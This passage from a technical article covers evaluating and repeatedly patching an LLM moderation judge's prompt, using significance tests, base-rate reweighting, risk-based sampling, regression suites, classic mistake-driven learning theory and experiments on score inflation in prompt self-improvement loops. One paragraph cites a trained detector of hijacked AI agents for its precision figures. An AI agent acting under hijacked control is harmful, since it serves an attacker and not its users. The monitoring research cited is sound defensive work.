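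Agreement here means 1 minus the average distance between the judge's score and the experts'. Ten questions with four scores each give 40 scores, so a gain of 0.062 is a net improvement of five half-steps. In the best case, five scores moved a half-step closer to the experts' and none moved away, which would give a p-value of $2/2^5$, or about 0.06. If eight scores improved and three got worse, it would be 0.23. Both p-values are too low, because four scores for the same answer are hardly independent.

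The test could have revealed a serious failure, such as examples that made the judge ignore its grading scale, but it can't establish that the examples helped. Assuming eight improvements and three deteriorations, a test would need at least 33 questions to have a good chance of confirming a gain of this size. Granqvist and colleagues also report that cases where the judge was too strict about completeness fell from seven to five, but those counts appear to cover all 30 questions, including the 20 that supplied the examples.

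### From the test set to live traffic

Past mistakes are the easiest test cases to collect, but by themselves they are useless for comparing prompts. The old prompt got all of them wrong, so they can show what a new prompt fixes but not what it breaks. On the 324 mistakes from one day in the running example, a judge that allowed everything would be right 91% of the time. Adding cases that the old prompt judged correctly shows what the new prompt breaks, but the error rate then depends on how many of each kind the operator includes.

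Half of the 400 messages in the example are harmful, compared with 2% of live traffic, which is a milder version of this problem. Reweighting by base rate corrects for it. The forum gets 200 harmful and 9,800 harmless messages a day, so each of the 200 harmful test messages counts as one message a day and each of the 200 harmless ones counts as 49.

| Estimate per day | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
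| Harmful messages missed | 30 | 22 |
| Harmless messages blocked | 294 | 343 |
| Total errors | 324 | 365 |
| Precision | 37% | 34% |

The patch made seven fewer errors on the test set but would make 41 more a day on the forum. It could still be worth using if missing a harmful message is more than about six times as bad as blocking a harmless one. But the estimate of 49 more harmless messages blocked each day is based on a net change of one test message, so the operator needs a much larger sample of harmless messages before relying on it.

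*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends balanced accuracy for choosing between judges because it doesn't depend on the base rate. On a test set split evenly between the two classes, balanced accuracy equals plain accuracy, so it would favour this patch, which is a reason to report both error rates as well.

Reweighting by base rate assumes that the harmless test messages are typical of harmless messages on the forum. If many of them are old over-blocks or near-threats, the estimate will be wrong even with the right base rate. Abbasi and colleagues measured the effect of such a mismatch on a trained detector of hijacked AI agents. The detector ranked a hijacked session above a normal one 87.9% of the time, but with 2% of sessions hijacked, its precision was only 0.076. Changing the share of deliberately tricky sessions among the normal ones moved precision between 0.039 and 0.117. *How to Correctly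 Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) similarly points out that the data people collect to study an LLM judge's errors often differs from the data it is used on.

### A separate sample of harmful messages

A random sample of traffic avoids these distortions but contains too few harmful messages to estimate recall precisely. About 20 of 1,000 random messages are harmful, which gives a margin of error of about 16 points. Taking harmful messages from those the judge has blocked doesn't help, because the old prompt caught all of them and the patch can't do better.

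*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes Pinterest's solution. A separate model gives each item a risk score, and items with higher scores or more viewers are more likely to be sampled. Every item has some chance of selection. Each sampled item is then weighted by 1 divided by its probability of selection, which removes the bias towards risky content. In three policy areas, using the risk scores made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample.

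Suppose a second model marks 1,000 of the forum's 10,000 messages that day as risky, including 150 of the 200 harmful ones. The operator labels 500 of the risky messages, each with a weight of 2, and 500 of the other 9,000, each with a weight of 18. The sample should contain about 78 harmful messages, compared with 20 in a random sample of the same size. But about three of the 78 will come from the low-risk group and count for 18 each, so the margin of error on recall shrinks only to about 12 points. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, relying too heavily on the risk score made the estimates less precise for the same reason. Uneven sampling worked better in *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), where sampling equally from ten bands of model confidence made the variance of the recall estimate almost three times smaller than with random sampling.

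### Labelling only the disagreements

To compare two prompts on live traffic, the operator can run the new one in the background for a day, without acting on its verdicts, and have people label only the messages on which the prompts disagree. The other messages don't need labels, because McNemar's test counts only the verdicts that the new prompt fixes or breaks.

If the rates in the 400-message test held, the prompts would disagree on about 161 of the day's 10,000 messages:

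| | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 11 | 3 |
| Harmless | 49 | 98 |

A split of 49 to 98 would almost never occur by chance, so one day and 161 labels would be enough to answer the question about over-blocking, which 400 labels could not. The question about harmful messages would probably take a second day, because a split of 11 to 3 has a p-value of about 0.06. This method needs one extra run of the judge per message, and it can't detect mistakes that both prompts make, so it can't replace the estimate of recall. Reviewers should still label blind, with some undisputed messages mixed in.

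### Regression suites

A regression suite is a stored set of cases that the judge must still get right whenever the prompt changes. A moderation judge's suite might hold a few plain violations of each rule, some ordinary harmless messages, and cases that earlier patches fixed or broke. Running it takes minutes and requires no new labels. Cases that are also in the prompt should be reworded for the suite, because otherwise the judge could just copy the verdict.

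The operator should include only cases that the judge gets right on repeated runs. With 100 cases that each have a 1% chance of failing on any run, at least one will fail in 63% of runs even if the prompt hasn't changed. If a case fails after a patch, a few reruns will show whether the failure is real.

A patch can pass the suite and still cause many new over-blocks. Suppose the suite contains 100 messages drawn at random from the harmless ones that the judge allows, and a patch breaks none of them. At the 95% confidence level, the patch could still break almost 3% of such messages, which would be about 280 more over-blocks a day, nearly double the current number. Hand-picked cases don't support even that estimate, because they cover only the kinds of damage that somebody has thought of or seen. Any suite also becomes less informative as the operator keeps using it to choose patches.

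### Repairing or undoing a patch

The cases a patch breaks show what it got wrong, so they can guide the next attempt. *SEPO* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to edit prompts automatically. One language model does the task, and a second edits its instructions. After each edit, SEPO records which training examples the edit fixed and which it broke. For the next revision of that prompt, SEPO gives the second model up to two broken examples, one fixed example to preserve, and three others from the training set.

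The records show that even useful edits break some training examples. SEPO's edits broke two for every three they fixed, and only 61% of the edits fixed more than they broke. When the researchers replaced the newly broken examples with random current errors, that share fell to 51%, and accuracy on fresh test cases fell from 61.1% to 59.9%.

A total score can hide the examples a patch breaks, as one SEPO run on sorting words alphabetically shows. An edit that specified the output format fixed 17 training examples and broke 6. The next edit told the model to check its sorted list against the original, which fixed 7 and broke 6. In some of the newly broken cases, the model repeated one word hundreds of times, so the following edit removed the check. That fixed 5 examples and broke 5, leaving the score at 32 out of 50. SEPO edits rules for reasoning and coding tasks, and these counts come from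 the examples it trained on, so they don't show how often patches to a judge would break correct verdicts.

The production loop that Wahi describes can also undo an edit. If a revised prompt scores lower than before, one model diagnoses the new failures and another tries to repair the edit without bringing back the original mistake. After three failed attempts, the system restores the last good prompt. Over about 50 rounds, the loop's automatic checks intervened 13 times. Six of these interventions responded to drops in score, including one from 88.9% to 33.3%. A language model had read and approved all six edits before the system ran them.

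Wahi's held-out sets usually contained only four to eight cases, and he calls them a smoke alarm rather than a measurement. The risk of trusting small sets was clear when he tuned a judge of code quality. It matched the reference scores on 80% of the 15 cases used for tuning but on only 51.9% of all 54, which implies about 41% on the 39 others. (A model had produced the reference scores for those 39, so some of the gap may come from the labels.)

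Small tests are more useful for rejecting a patch than for approving one. If a patch breaks five cases and fixes none, the exact p-value is 0.06, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, but few operators would keep that patch while they gathered more data. The old prompt is the safer default because its error rates are known. To return to it, the operator has to save every version of the prompt, along with the model and settings it ran on and the cases that each patch fixed and broke.

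## Whether repeated patching settles, cycles or drifts

Each patch changes which mistakes appear next, so repeated patching may never settle, even when individual patches pass their tests. There are no proofs about where this process ends for LLM judges. All the evidence in this section comes from some older classifiers that learn only from their mistakes, for which such proofs exist. Their guarantees mostly don't apply to prompts, but LLM judges probably share some of their failures.

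### Storing every mistake

Hart (1968), in *The condensed nearest neighbor rule*, described what is probably the closest ancestor of the patch loop. A nearest neighbour classifier gives each new case the label of the most similar stored case. Storing every labelled case makes it slow, so Hart's rule tries to store only the cases it needs. Angiulli (2007), in *Fast Nearest Neighbor Condensation for Large Data Sets Classification*, gives the steps:

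1. Put the first labelled case in the store and the rest in a pool.
2. Go through the pool, classifying each case by its nearest stored neighbour.
3. Whenever the answer is wrong, move that case into the store with its correct label.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a full pass moves nothing.

In this example, eight forum messages are scored for how violent their wording is. Those scored 1, 2, 3 and 5 are harmless, and those scored 7, 8, 9 and 10 are threats. The rule goes through them in ascending order and stores message 1 first. It classifies 2, 3 and 5 correctly, then gets 7 wrong and stores it. On the second pass, message 5 is closer to 7 than to 1, so the rule gets it wrong and stores it too. The third pass stores nothing new. The table compares this run with two others.

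| Order and labels | Stored messages | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ascending order | 1, 7, 5 | 3 |
| 5 and 7 first, then the rest in ascending order | 5, 7 | 2 |
| The same, but with message 2 wrongly labelled "block" | 5, 7, 2, 3, 1 | 3 |

The rule must stop because every pass except the last removes at least one case from a finite pool, and the rule never puts any back. The stored cases then classify the whole set correctly, since each stored case is its own nearest neighbour. Wilson and Martinez point out in a survey of such methods that this requires labels that don't contradict each other. If two identical messages have opposite labels, no store can classify both correctly, and a version of the rule that repeats until it makes no mistakes will run forever.

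The first two rows of the table show that the result depends on the order of the cases, so Angiulli recommends running Hart's rule on several shuffled copies of the data. On 9,000 points divided into two classes by a circle, Hart's rule kept 170, while Angiulli's method, which gives the same result in any order, kept 140. In a patch loop, the order depends on which mistakes someone notices first.

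The wrong label in the third row does more damage. The rule stores message 2 because its neighbours have a different label, and then has to store messages 1 and 3 so that message 2 doesn't cause them to be misclassified. One bad label has increased the store from two cases to five, and any new message with a score near 2 will now be blocked. Wilson and Martinez describe both effects, and add that a wrong case often determines the label for a wider range of new cases in the store than it did in the full data, because some of the correct cases around it are gone.

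### Dropping examples with a poor record

Hart's rule goes over the same cases until it gets them all right, whereas a forum judge mostly sees new messages. *Instance-Based Learning Algorithms* (Aha, Kibler and Albert, 1991) studies IB2, a version closer to the patch loop, which handles each case once, as it arrives, and stores those it gets wrong. The table compares IB2's accuracy on new cases with that of a classifier that stores every case.

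| Data | Everything stored | Only mistakes stored | Share of cases IB2 stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes in the US Congress | 91.8% | 90.9% | 11% |
| Heart disease, Cleveland | 75.7% | 71.4% | 30% |
| Simulated waveforms, noisy | 75.2% | 69.6% | 33% |
| Simulated digit displays, noisy | 70.5% | 62.4% | 42% |

Learning only from mistakes lowered scores by almost nothing on the voting records, which are nearly free of noise, and by 4 to 8 points on the other data. The heart disease records had no artificial noise, but their 13 measurements don't fully determine who is ill. Patients who are exceptions to the pattern act like noise because they are poor guides to similar patients. A message whose verdict depends on a thread the judge can't see would probably have the same effect.

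Aha and colleagues also looked at what IB2 had stored from 250 artificial cases. At a noise level of 10%, 20 of its 76 stored cases were noisy. (The noise was in the descriptions of the cases rather than in their labels, but the result is similar, because a case with a wrong description often has the wrong label for where it appears to lie.)

Their remedy, IB3, tracks how often each stored case would have classified later cases correctly. It uses a case only if that accuracy is significantly higher than the overall frequency of the case's label, and drops the case if the accuracy is significantly lower. From the same 250 cases, IB3 ended up using 25, none of them noisy.

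Comparing an example's record with its label's frequency matters a lot when one label dominates. In the running example, 98% of messages are harmless, so an "allow" example that agrees with 95% of the messages around it does worse than a rule of allowing everything. A "block" example that agrees with 30% of its neighbours does far better than chance, which would give 2%.

When the artificial data had no noise, IB3 was slightly less accurate than IB2 because it treated some good cases near the boundary as noisy. Aha and colleagues warn that this problem gets worse when a category includes several small, isolated groups of exceptions. Moderation policies contain many such exceptions, and patches are often written to teach them, so an operator who dropped every example with a poor record might remove some of the most useful ones.

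An LLM judge's output also doesn't show which example decided a verdict, so there is no ready-made record of how each example performs. An operator could approximate one by finding the 20 or so reviewed messages most similar to each example and counting how many have the same correct verdict as the example. A low count should prompt a second look at the example's label, not automatic removal. Nobody appears to have tested this method on an LLM judge.

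### The perceptron's mistake bound

Rosenblatt's perceptron (1958) has a stronger guarantee, which limits the total number of mistakes, even on cases the classifier has never seen. Each message is a list of numbers $x$, with a label $y$ of +1 for "block" and −1 for "allow". The perceptron keeps a list of weights $w$, which all start at zero, and blocks a message when $w\cdot x$ is positive. It changes the weights only after a mistake, when it replaces $w$ with $w + yx$.

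Now assume that some boundary separates the two classes perfectly. Let $u$ be a vector of length 1 that defines this boundary, $\gamma$ the margin, meaning the distance from the boundary to the closest message, and $R$ the length of the longest $x$. Freund and Schapire (1999), in *Large Margin Classification Using the Perceptron Algorithm*, give the classic proof, due to Block and Novikoff, that the perceptron makes at most $(R/\gamma)^2$ mistakes. It has two parts:

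- Each mistake raises $w\cdot u$ by at least $\gamma$, so after $M$ mistakes it is at least $M\gamma$.
- Each mistake raises the squared length of $w$ by at most $R^2$, because the perceptron only adds $yx$ when $w$ pointed the wrong way for that message. After $M$ mistakes, the length is at most $R\sqrt{M}$.

Since $u$ has length 1, $w\cdot u$ can't exceed the length of $w$. Therefore

$$M\gamma \le R\sqrt{M}, \quad\text{which gives}\quad M \le \left(\frac{R}{\gamma}\right)^2.$$

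With $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes, however many messages it processes. If the nearest message is ten times closer to the boundary, the limit rises to 10,000.

One version of the perceptron looks a lot like a judge with examples. The kernel perceptron, which Mohri and Rostamizadeh, in *Perceptron Mistake Bounds*, describe, stores its past mistakes and classifies a new message $x$ by the sign of

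$$\sum_t \alpha_t\, y_t\, K(x_t, x).$$

Here $x_t$ is a stored mistake, $y_t$ its correct label, $K$ a measure of similarity and $\alpha_t$ the number of times the perceptron got that message wrong. Every stored mistake contributes to the classification of every new message, with more weight if the two are similar. The same kind of bound holds, so for separable data the list of stored mistakes eventually stops growing.

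### When no boundary separates the classes

If no boundary separates the classes, the perceptron never settles. The simplest case is one message that two reviewers labelled differently. Let $x = 1$, and count $w\cdot x = 0$ as a mistake, as the proof does. The "block" label moves $w$ from 0 to 1, the "allow" label moves it back to 0, and the perceptron makes two mistakes in every round.

The weights stay within limits, by the perceptron cycling theorem. *On Herding and the Perceptron Cycling Theorem*, by Gelfand, Chen and colleagues, uses the theorem to analyse such loops. It also reports a test on an artificial dataset in which two banana-shaped classes curve around each other. A perceptron with only three adjustable weights oscillated, and its boundary was nearly straight on average, but a classifier with 20 additional internal features didn't oscillate. So a loop can oscillate even when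 every label is right, if the classifier is too simple to separate the classes. A judge that could only become stricter or more lenient would have the same trouble with a policy that allows violent jokes and forbids polite threats.

Freund and Schapire extended the bound to data with exceptions. Their limit on the number of mistakes is $((R+D)/\gamma)^2$, where $D$ is the square root of the sum of the squared amounts by which messages fall short of the margin $\gamma$. With $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.1$ as before, a message with a wrong label falls short by at least 0.2. A hundred such messages at that minimum give $D = 2$ and raise the limit from 100 mistakes to 900, and four hundred raise it to 2,500. If reviewers keep making errors at a steady rate, the limit keeps rising, so it doesn't guarantee that the corrections will ever end.

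The latest set of weights may be a bad one, so researchers have looked for better ways to choose which version to use. The pocket method keeps the version that lasted longest before its next mistake. Another approach tests all the versions on separate data and keeps the best. Freund and Schapire let every version vote and count the votes of longer-lasting versions more heavily. Testing on separate data is the most practical approach for prompts, because voting requires a judge call for each version, and how long a prompt lasts depends on how many messages people reviewed.

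### Boosting and wrong labels

Boosting also concentrates on mistakes, but by changing how much each case counts. It trains a series of simple classifiers, each time giving more weight to the cases that earlier classifiers got wrong, and combines their votes. In AdaBoost, the best-known version, the cases that the latest classifier got wrong receive half of the total weight in the next round.

If 200 of 10,000 messages have wrong labels, a first classifier that is right about every message appears to make 200 mistakes. AdaBoost then gives those 200 messages half of the total weight when training the next classifier, so each counts 49 times as much as a correctly labelled message. Picking patches from a judge's disagreements with its reviewers concentrates label errors in much the same way.

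Long and Servedio proved that for any rate of random label errors, however low, there is a dataset on which a standard kind of boosting is 100% accurate when trained on clean labels and no better than a coin toss when trained on noisy ones. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, showed that the failure on this data comes from the type of classifier, rather than from boosting itself or the way it measures error, as many earlier papers had claimed. A linear classifier fails, but boosted decision trees and nearest neighbour classifiers learn the best possible predictions from the same noisy data.

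The dataset has only four points in a plane, two of them identical, and each point has many correct labels for every wrong one. A linear classifier uses the same two weights for all the points, so a wrong label at one point can change its answers at the others. A tree can treat each point separately and choose the majority label there. By analogy, label errors should harm a judge most when examples shift the threshold it applies to every message, and less when they affect only similar messages. But a tree needs most of the labels at each point to be correct, and a wrong example in a prompt is often the only one of its kind.

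### Where an LLM judge breaks the assumptions

Hart's proof depends on a stored case being its own nearest neighbour. But a judge can still get a message wrong when that message is in its prompt with the right verdict, as participants in the filter-writing study by Wang and colleagues found. The same mistake can then recur week after week. The kernel perceptron corrects repeated mistakes by raising $\alpha_t$ until the stored case outweighs the others, but pasting an example into a prompt a second time doesn't reliably have that effect.

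In Hart's rule, a stored case affects only the messages that are closer to it than to any other stored case. Adding a case can break correct answers, as message 7 did for message 5, but only among those messages, and the next pass repairs them. An example in a prompt can also shift the judge's threshold for every message, and the examples added to fix the resulting mistakes can also affect distant messages.

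Both algorithms also assume unlimited room. In the third row of the table on Hart's rule, at least four messages (1, 2, 3 and 8, for example) must be stored to classify all eight correctly. With room for only three, at least one message would always be misclassified. Each correction would push out a stored message, sometimes one that was still needed, and the swapping would never end. Without the wrong label, storing two messages would be enough.

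A prompt with a limit of 20 examples can get into the same kind of loop. A patch for jokes about the heat replaces one about video games, the judge starts blocking gamers again, and a new patch for gamers replaces the one about the heat. The operator will keep seeing mistakes that look new, so it helps to search the old patches for each mistake before writing a new patch. If an earlier patch covered it, the list has probably run out of room, and a more general example or a sentence in the policy may cover both cases.

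### A model of oscillation

The simplest way for a loop to oscillate is to correct the threshold too strongly. The following model is an illustration, not a fit to any measured judge. Let $e$ be the threshold error in units of log-odds, positive when the judge is too strict and negative when it is too lenient. In each round, the operator sees which way the judge errs and adds examples that push it the other way. If $g$ is the strength of the correction as a multiple of the error, then

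$$e_{\text{next}} = e - g\,e = (1-g)\,e.$$

With $g = 1$, one round removes the error exactly. The table starts from an error of 1 and shows three other strengths.

| Round | $g = 0.5$ | $g = 1.5$ | $g = 2.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −1.20 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 0.13 | −0.13 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 2.07 |
| 5 | 0.03 | −0.03 | −2.49 |

At $g = 0.5$, the judge settles without switching between too lenient and too strict. At $g = 1.5$, it alternates between the two, but each swing is half as large as the last, and the errors are as small as in the first column. At $g = 2.2$, every correction overshoots by more than the original error, and the swings grow by 20% a round. The dividing line between settling and growing swings is $g = 2$, where the swings stay the same size. Real swings would eventually stop growing, because a judge that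 already blocks everything can't get stricter.

An operator can push $g$ to 2.2 without doing anything that looks extreme. If each "allow" example lowers the judge's log-odds of blocking by 0.05 and the judge is 0.5 too strict, ten examples would correct it. An operator who adds 22 lowers the log-odds by 1.1 and leaves the judge 0.6 too lenient. Half as many examples would make $g$ equal to 1.1, and each round would then remove 90% of the error. Smaller batches are the obvious remedy for oscillation, and adding examples in balanced pairs should prevent most of it.

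Delay can cause oscillation even when the corrections are the right size. Appeals often take a week or two, so an operator may be correcting mistakes that the previous version of the prompt made. If each correction responds to the error one round earlier, the rule becomes $e_{\text{next}} = e - g\,e_{\text{previous}}$. With $g = 1$ and two starting errors of 1, the sequence runs 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 and then repeats. With this delay, the error settles only if $g$ is below 1. The operator can avoid the problem by rerunning the current prompt on the reported messages and then patching only those it still gets wrong.

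### How drift differs

The judge's threshold drifts when all the corrections push it the same way, whereas oscillation requires corrections in both directions. If the only reports are successful appeals, every patch is an example labeled "allow", and no patch moves the threshold back when the judge has become too lenient.

Suppose the threshold was right at the start and each week's appeals lower the log-odds of blocking by 0.1, a change too small to attract attention. After ten weeks, $e$ is −1. The probability that the judge blocks a particular veiled threat has fallen from 62% to 38%, and the judge has been letting it through since the sixth week.

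Each round of patches would probably push the judge toward leniency less than the last, because a more lenient judge blocks fewer harmless messages and so gets fewer appeals. This looks like convergence to the operator, who sees fewer complaints and writes fewer patches each week, even though the judge is letting more threats through. Smaller batches only slow the drift. To stop it, the operator has to review a sample of allowed messages as well as the appeals.

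### Telling the outcomes apart in a log

The log should record over-blocking and under-blocking separately for each round, measured on newly labelled messages that were not used in the patches. These invented figures show what four rounds might look like.

| Outcome | Over-blocking | Under-blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Settling | 3.0%, 2.3%, 2.1%, 2.1% | 15%, 13%, 12%, 12% |
| Oscillation | 3.0%, 1.6%, 3.1%, 1.5% | 15%, 23%, 14%, 24% |
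| Drift towards leniency | 3.0%, 2.6%, 2.2%, 1.8% | 15%, 17%, 20%, 23% |
| Getting worse at telling threats from harmless messages | 3.0%, 3.4%, 3.9%, 4.3% | 15%, 17%, 18%, 21% |

When the two rates move in opposite directions, the threshold is probably moving. It reverses direction each round in an oscillating loop and keeps moving the same way in a drifting one. A threshold shift can't explain both rates rising together, but wrong labels among the examples or a change in what people post could. If both rates stay flat while the judge gets more and more of its patched messages right, it is overfitting.

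Noise can easily look like these patterns. With 200 harmful messages per round, an under-blocking rate of 15% has a margin of error of about 5 points, so a change from 15% to 18% could easily be noise. If the true rate never changed, six measurements in a row would still alternate up and down about 17% of the time, but they would rise or fall steadily only 0.3% of the time. A steady trend is much better evidence of a real change than alternation is. Alternation would be more convincing if both rates did it in opposite directions over six rounds, which would happen by chance only about 1.4% of the time.

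Changes in the messages or the reviewers can also move the two error rates, so the operator should run the original, unpatched prompt on each round's sample as well. If its rates change in the same way, the messages or the reviewers have changed. If only the patched prompt's rates change, the patches are responsible.

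## What repeated prompt revision did in experiments

No published experiment appears to have tested the patch loop by adding a judge's own mistakes to its prompt as examples over many rounds and tracking its accuracy on held-out messages. In the closest experiments, researchers revised a prompt's instructions, or other parts of an AI system, in response to mistakes. As in a careful patch loop, they tested each change on a small set of labelled cases and kept it if the score went up, and this way of choosing changes caused many of the problems.

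### The winner's curse

Suppose an operator writes four new versions of a prompt, each right on 80% of messages, just like the old one, and tests each version on its own sample of 50 messages. Chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of 5.7 points, so the best of the four will score about 86% on average. The best of 16 versions would score about 90%. This tendency for the best of several noisy scores to be too high is called the winner's curse. Testing all the versions on the same 50 messages reduces the effect, because an unusually easy or hard sample tends to shift their scores together, but doesn't remove it.

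The selection set is the set of labelled cases used to decide which version of the prompt to keep. Held-out cases are not used to write patches or choose among them. A prompt's inflation is its score on the selection set minus its score on held-out cases.

Reusing one selection set lets score inflation build up over rounds. A version that wins by luck keeps its lucky score in the next round because it is tested on the same messages, and only a luckier or better version can replace it. Four rounds with four versions each are then roughly like picking the best of 16. Testing the winner on new messages would give it a new score that didn't include its earlier luck.

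*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposed a reusable holdout for this problem. An analyst can do anything with one dataset but can query the held-out data only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. If a result is about the same on both datasets, the algorithm returns the number from the first, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out cases. If the results differ, it returns the held-out number with random noise added. Because these answers reveal so little, the analyst can reuse the held-out data many times. Most of the loops in the following experiments had no such protection.

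### Twenty rounds of rewriting

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. The models sorted questions into 50 types (a dataset called TREC), sorted bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) or solved school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Each loop started from a single sentence, such as "Classify the question." One round had four steps:

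1. Show the model its current instruction and four cases it got wrong, with the right answers.
2. Have it write four new instructions.
3. Score them on a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 cases, which stays the same in every round.
4. Keep the best new instruction if it scores higher than the current one.

Hu and Tang measured the real effect on 600 held-out cases. Their loops revised instructions and did not accumulate examples. The model used the four mistakes only to rewrite the instruction, which it was told to improve for the task in general.

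The first rewrite of the one-sentence instruction often helped, especially on TREC. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task. On average, these later rewrites lowered held-out accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Using a larger model to write the instructions made little difference to these figures.

For the main study, Hu and Tang fixed their hypotheses in advance and ran each loop eight times. The table shows the average results in percentage points.

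| Task and model size | Real gain, 16 cases | Inflation, 16 cases | Real gain, 256 cases | Inflation, 256 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5 billion | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| TREC, 7 billion | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| Banking77, 1.5 billion | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

Final scores were inflated by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection cases and by 1 to 5 points with 256. On Banking77, the score on the small selection set rose 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly. Excluding the starting instruction's own inflation, average inflation with 16 cases rose from 7.6 points in the first three rounds to 13.6 in the last ten, while inflation with 256 cases stayed below 2 points.

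A simple formula explains why 16 cases are so few. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the rewrites' true effects, $v$ the variance of the noise on a single case, and $n$ the number of selection cases. The share of the winner's lead over the round's average that is real is then about

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + v/n}.$$

With $s = 0.03$ (3 points) and $v = 0.06$, which is typical of these loops, 19% of the lead is real with 16 cases and 79% is real with 256 cases. Hu and Tang measured real shares between 1% and 51% with 16 cases.

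A larger selection set didn't keep harmful edits out. Over the four rows of the table, 19 of the 69 edits that the loops accepted with 16 cases lowered held-out accuracy, and so did 49 of the 150 they accepted with 256. The harm was usually smaller with 256 cases, though. Only 11% of those edits cost 1.8 points or more, against 19% with 16 cases. (The 600 held-out cases can't reliably detect smaller differences, so the counts are rough.)

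### A lucky score as a barrier

Inflation also makes the current prompt harder to beat, which Hu and Tang call lock-in. Lock-in could make a loop stop accepting edits and look as if it has converged. In exploratory runs, 61% of new instructions outscored the current one in the first round, but only 1.7% did after the tenth. Lock-in was probably not the main reason for this drop, because the share of new instructions that were really better by more than 1.8 points fell almost as steeply, from 32% to 2.3%.

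One remedy is to draw a new selection set every round, which Hu and Tang tried on TREC with 64 cases and three runs. The loops accepted 33 edits, compared with 16 when the set was reused, but the real gain was smaller, at 14.4 points instead of 21.3. When most edits are harmful, a lucky score for the current prompt helps by making them harder to accept. The test was small and the two sets of runs weren't perfectly matched, but the result is a reason not to rely on fresh selection cases alone.

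### Starting from a prompt that works

Most judges that people patch already have a competent prompt, so the large gains from rewriting a single sentence are little evidence of how much revision would help them. Hu and Tang therefore restarted the loop from an instruction that a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, had written in an earlier run. They did the same with GEPA, a program that improves prompts by having a model reflect on failures. The gain they report is the rise in score on the selection set.

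| Method and task | Reported gain, 16 cases | Real gain, 16 cases | Reported gain, 256 cases | Real gain, 256 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop, TREC | 14.8 | −1.5 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Loop, Banking77 | 11.7 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| GEPA, TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

Scores on small selection sets showed double-digit improvements all four times, but the largest real improvement was 4.1 points. Larger selection sets made these estimates far more accurate but didn't always lead to better prompts. GEPA did slightly better with 16 selection cases, perhaps because testing each prompt on fewer cases let it try about ten times as many prompts.

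### Auditing the result

Across 151 runs with 16 selection cases, the loops' reported gains were 10.8 points too high on average. Hu and Tang removed this average bias by scoring the starting instruction and the current one on 64 cases that the loop had never used. This takes 128 model runs, a tenth of what the loop needs. The typical error of the reported gain fell from 15.5 points to 5.7. That is still nearly as large as the average real gain of 6.2 points, so 64 cases are enough to detect a badly inflated score but not to confirm a small improvement. Using 128 cases reduced the error only to 4.4 points.

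An audit set stays unbiased only while nobody acts on its results. If an operator undoes patches whenever the audit score drops, the audit set becomes a second selection set. For a moderation judge, half of the 64 messages should be harmful, because a random sample would contain only about one harmful message. Even with 32 harmful messages, each one changes the measured recall by about 3 percentage points.

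*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for the end of a search, when a few candidate prompts remain. It repeatedly splits a pool of unused cases in two, uses one part to decide how much weight each prompt gets, and scores the result on the other part. The average over many splits estimates how well this way of choosing works on new cases. The top prompt's score on earlier cases is a less reliable guide because it can partly reflect luck.

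### Stricter rules for accepting edits

Another approach is to require more evidence before accepting an edit. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares repeatedly keeping whichever edit scores better to testing many hypotheses on one dataset and believing the winners. Its statistical gate works like a series of bets on the test cases, starting with a stake of 1. Each case the edit fixes multiplies the stake by 1.5, each case it breaks multiplies the stake by 0.5, and other cases leave it unchanged. The gate accepts the edit as soon as the stake reaches 20 and rejects it if the cases run out first.

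If an edit is as likely to break a case as to fix one, the stake stays the same on average, since $(1.5+0.5)/2 = 1$. Its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how often anyone checks. Eight fixed cases in a row are enough for an edit to pass. The earlier patch for veiled threats, which fixed 12 cases and broke 5, would end with a stake of about 4. It would fail unless most of the fixed cases came early enough for the stake to reach 20 along the way. The 5% limit applies to each edit separately, so 100 useless edits could still produce about five false acceptances.

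ZayxShawn tested the gate on small Qwen models with 40 selection cases that the loop reused every round. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, and removing it raised accuracy by more than 50 points. Keep-if-better accepted about three edits per run, and 30% to 42% of them brought no real improvement. PACE accepted only the edit that removed the instruction. In another experiment, no edit could bring a real improvement, and the models' answers varied randomly. Keep-if-better accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and the smallest model's accuracy fell by 4.9 points. PACE accepted almost nothing.

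Hu and Tang's results are less favourable to gates. Strict rules avoided losses when they tested single decisions on fresh cases. With 16 cases, the average keep-if-better decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points, while PACE left it almost unchanged. But no gate in the main study reliably beat keep-if-better over a whole run. On TREC with 16 cases, McNemar's test accepted only three edits in 16 runs and missed 7 to 12 points of real gain. Two other gates finished about 2 points behind keep-if-better on average, a difference that could be due to chance. The main study didn't include PACE, but in an earlier trial with 16 cases, a similar betting rule accepted no edits.

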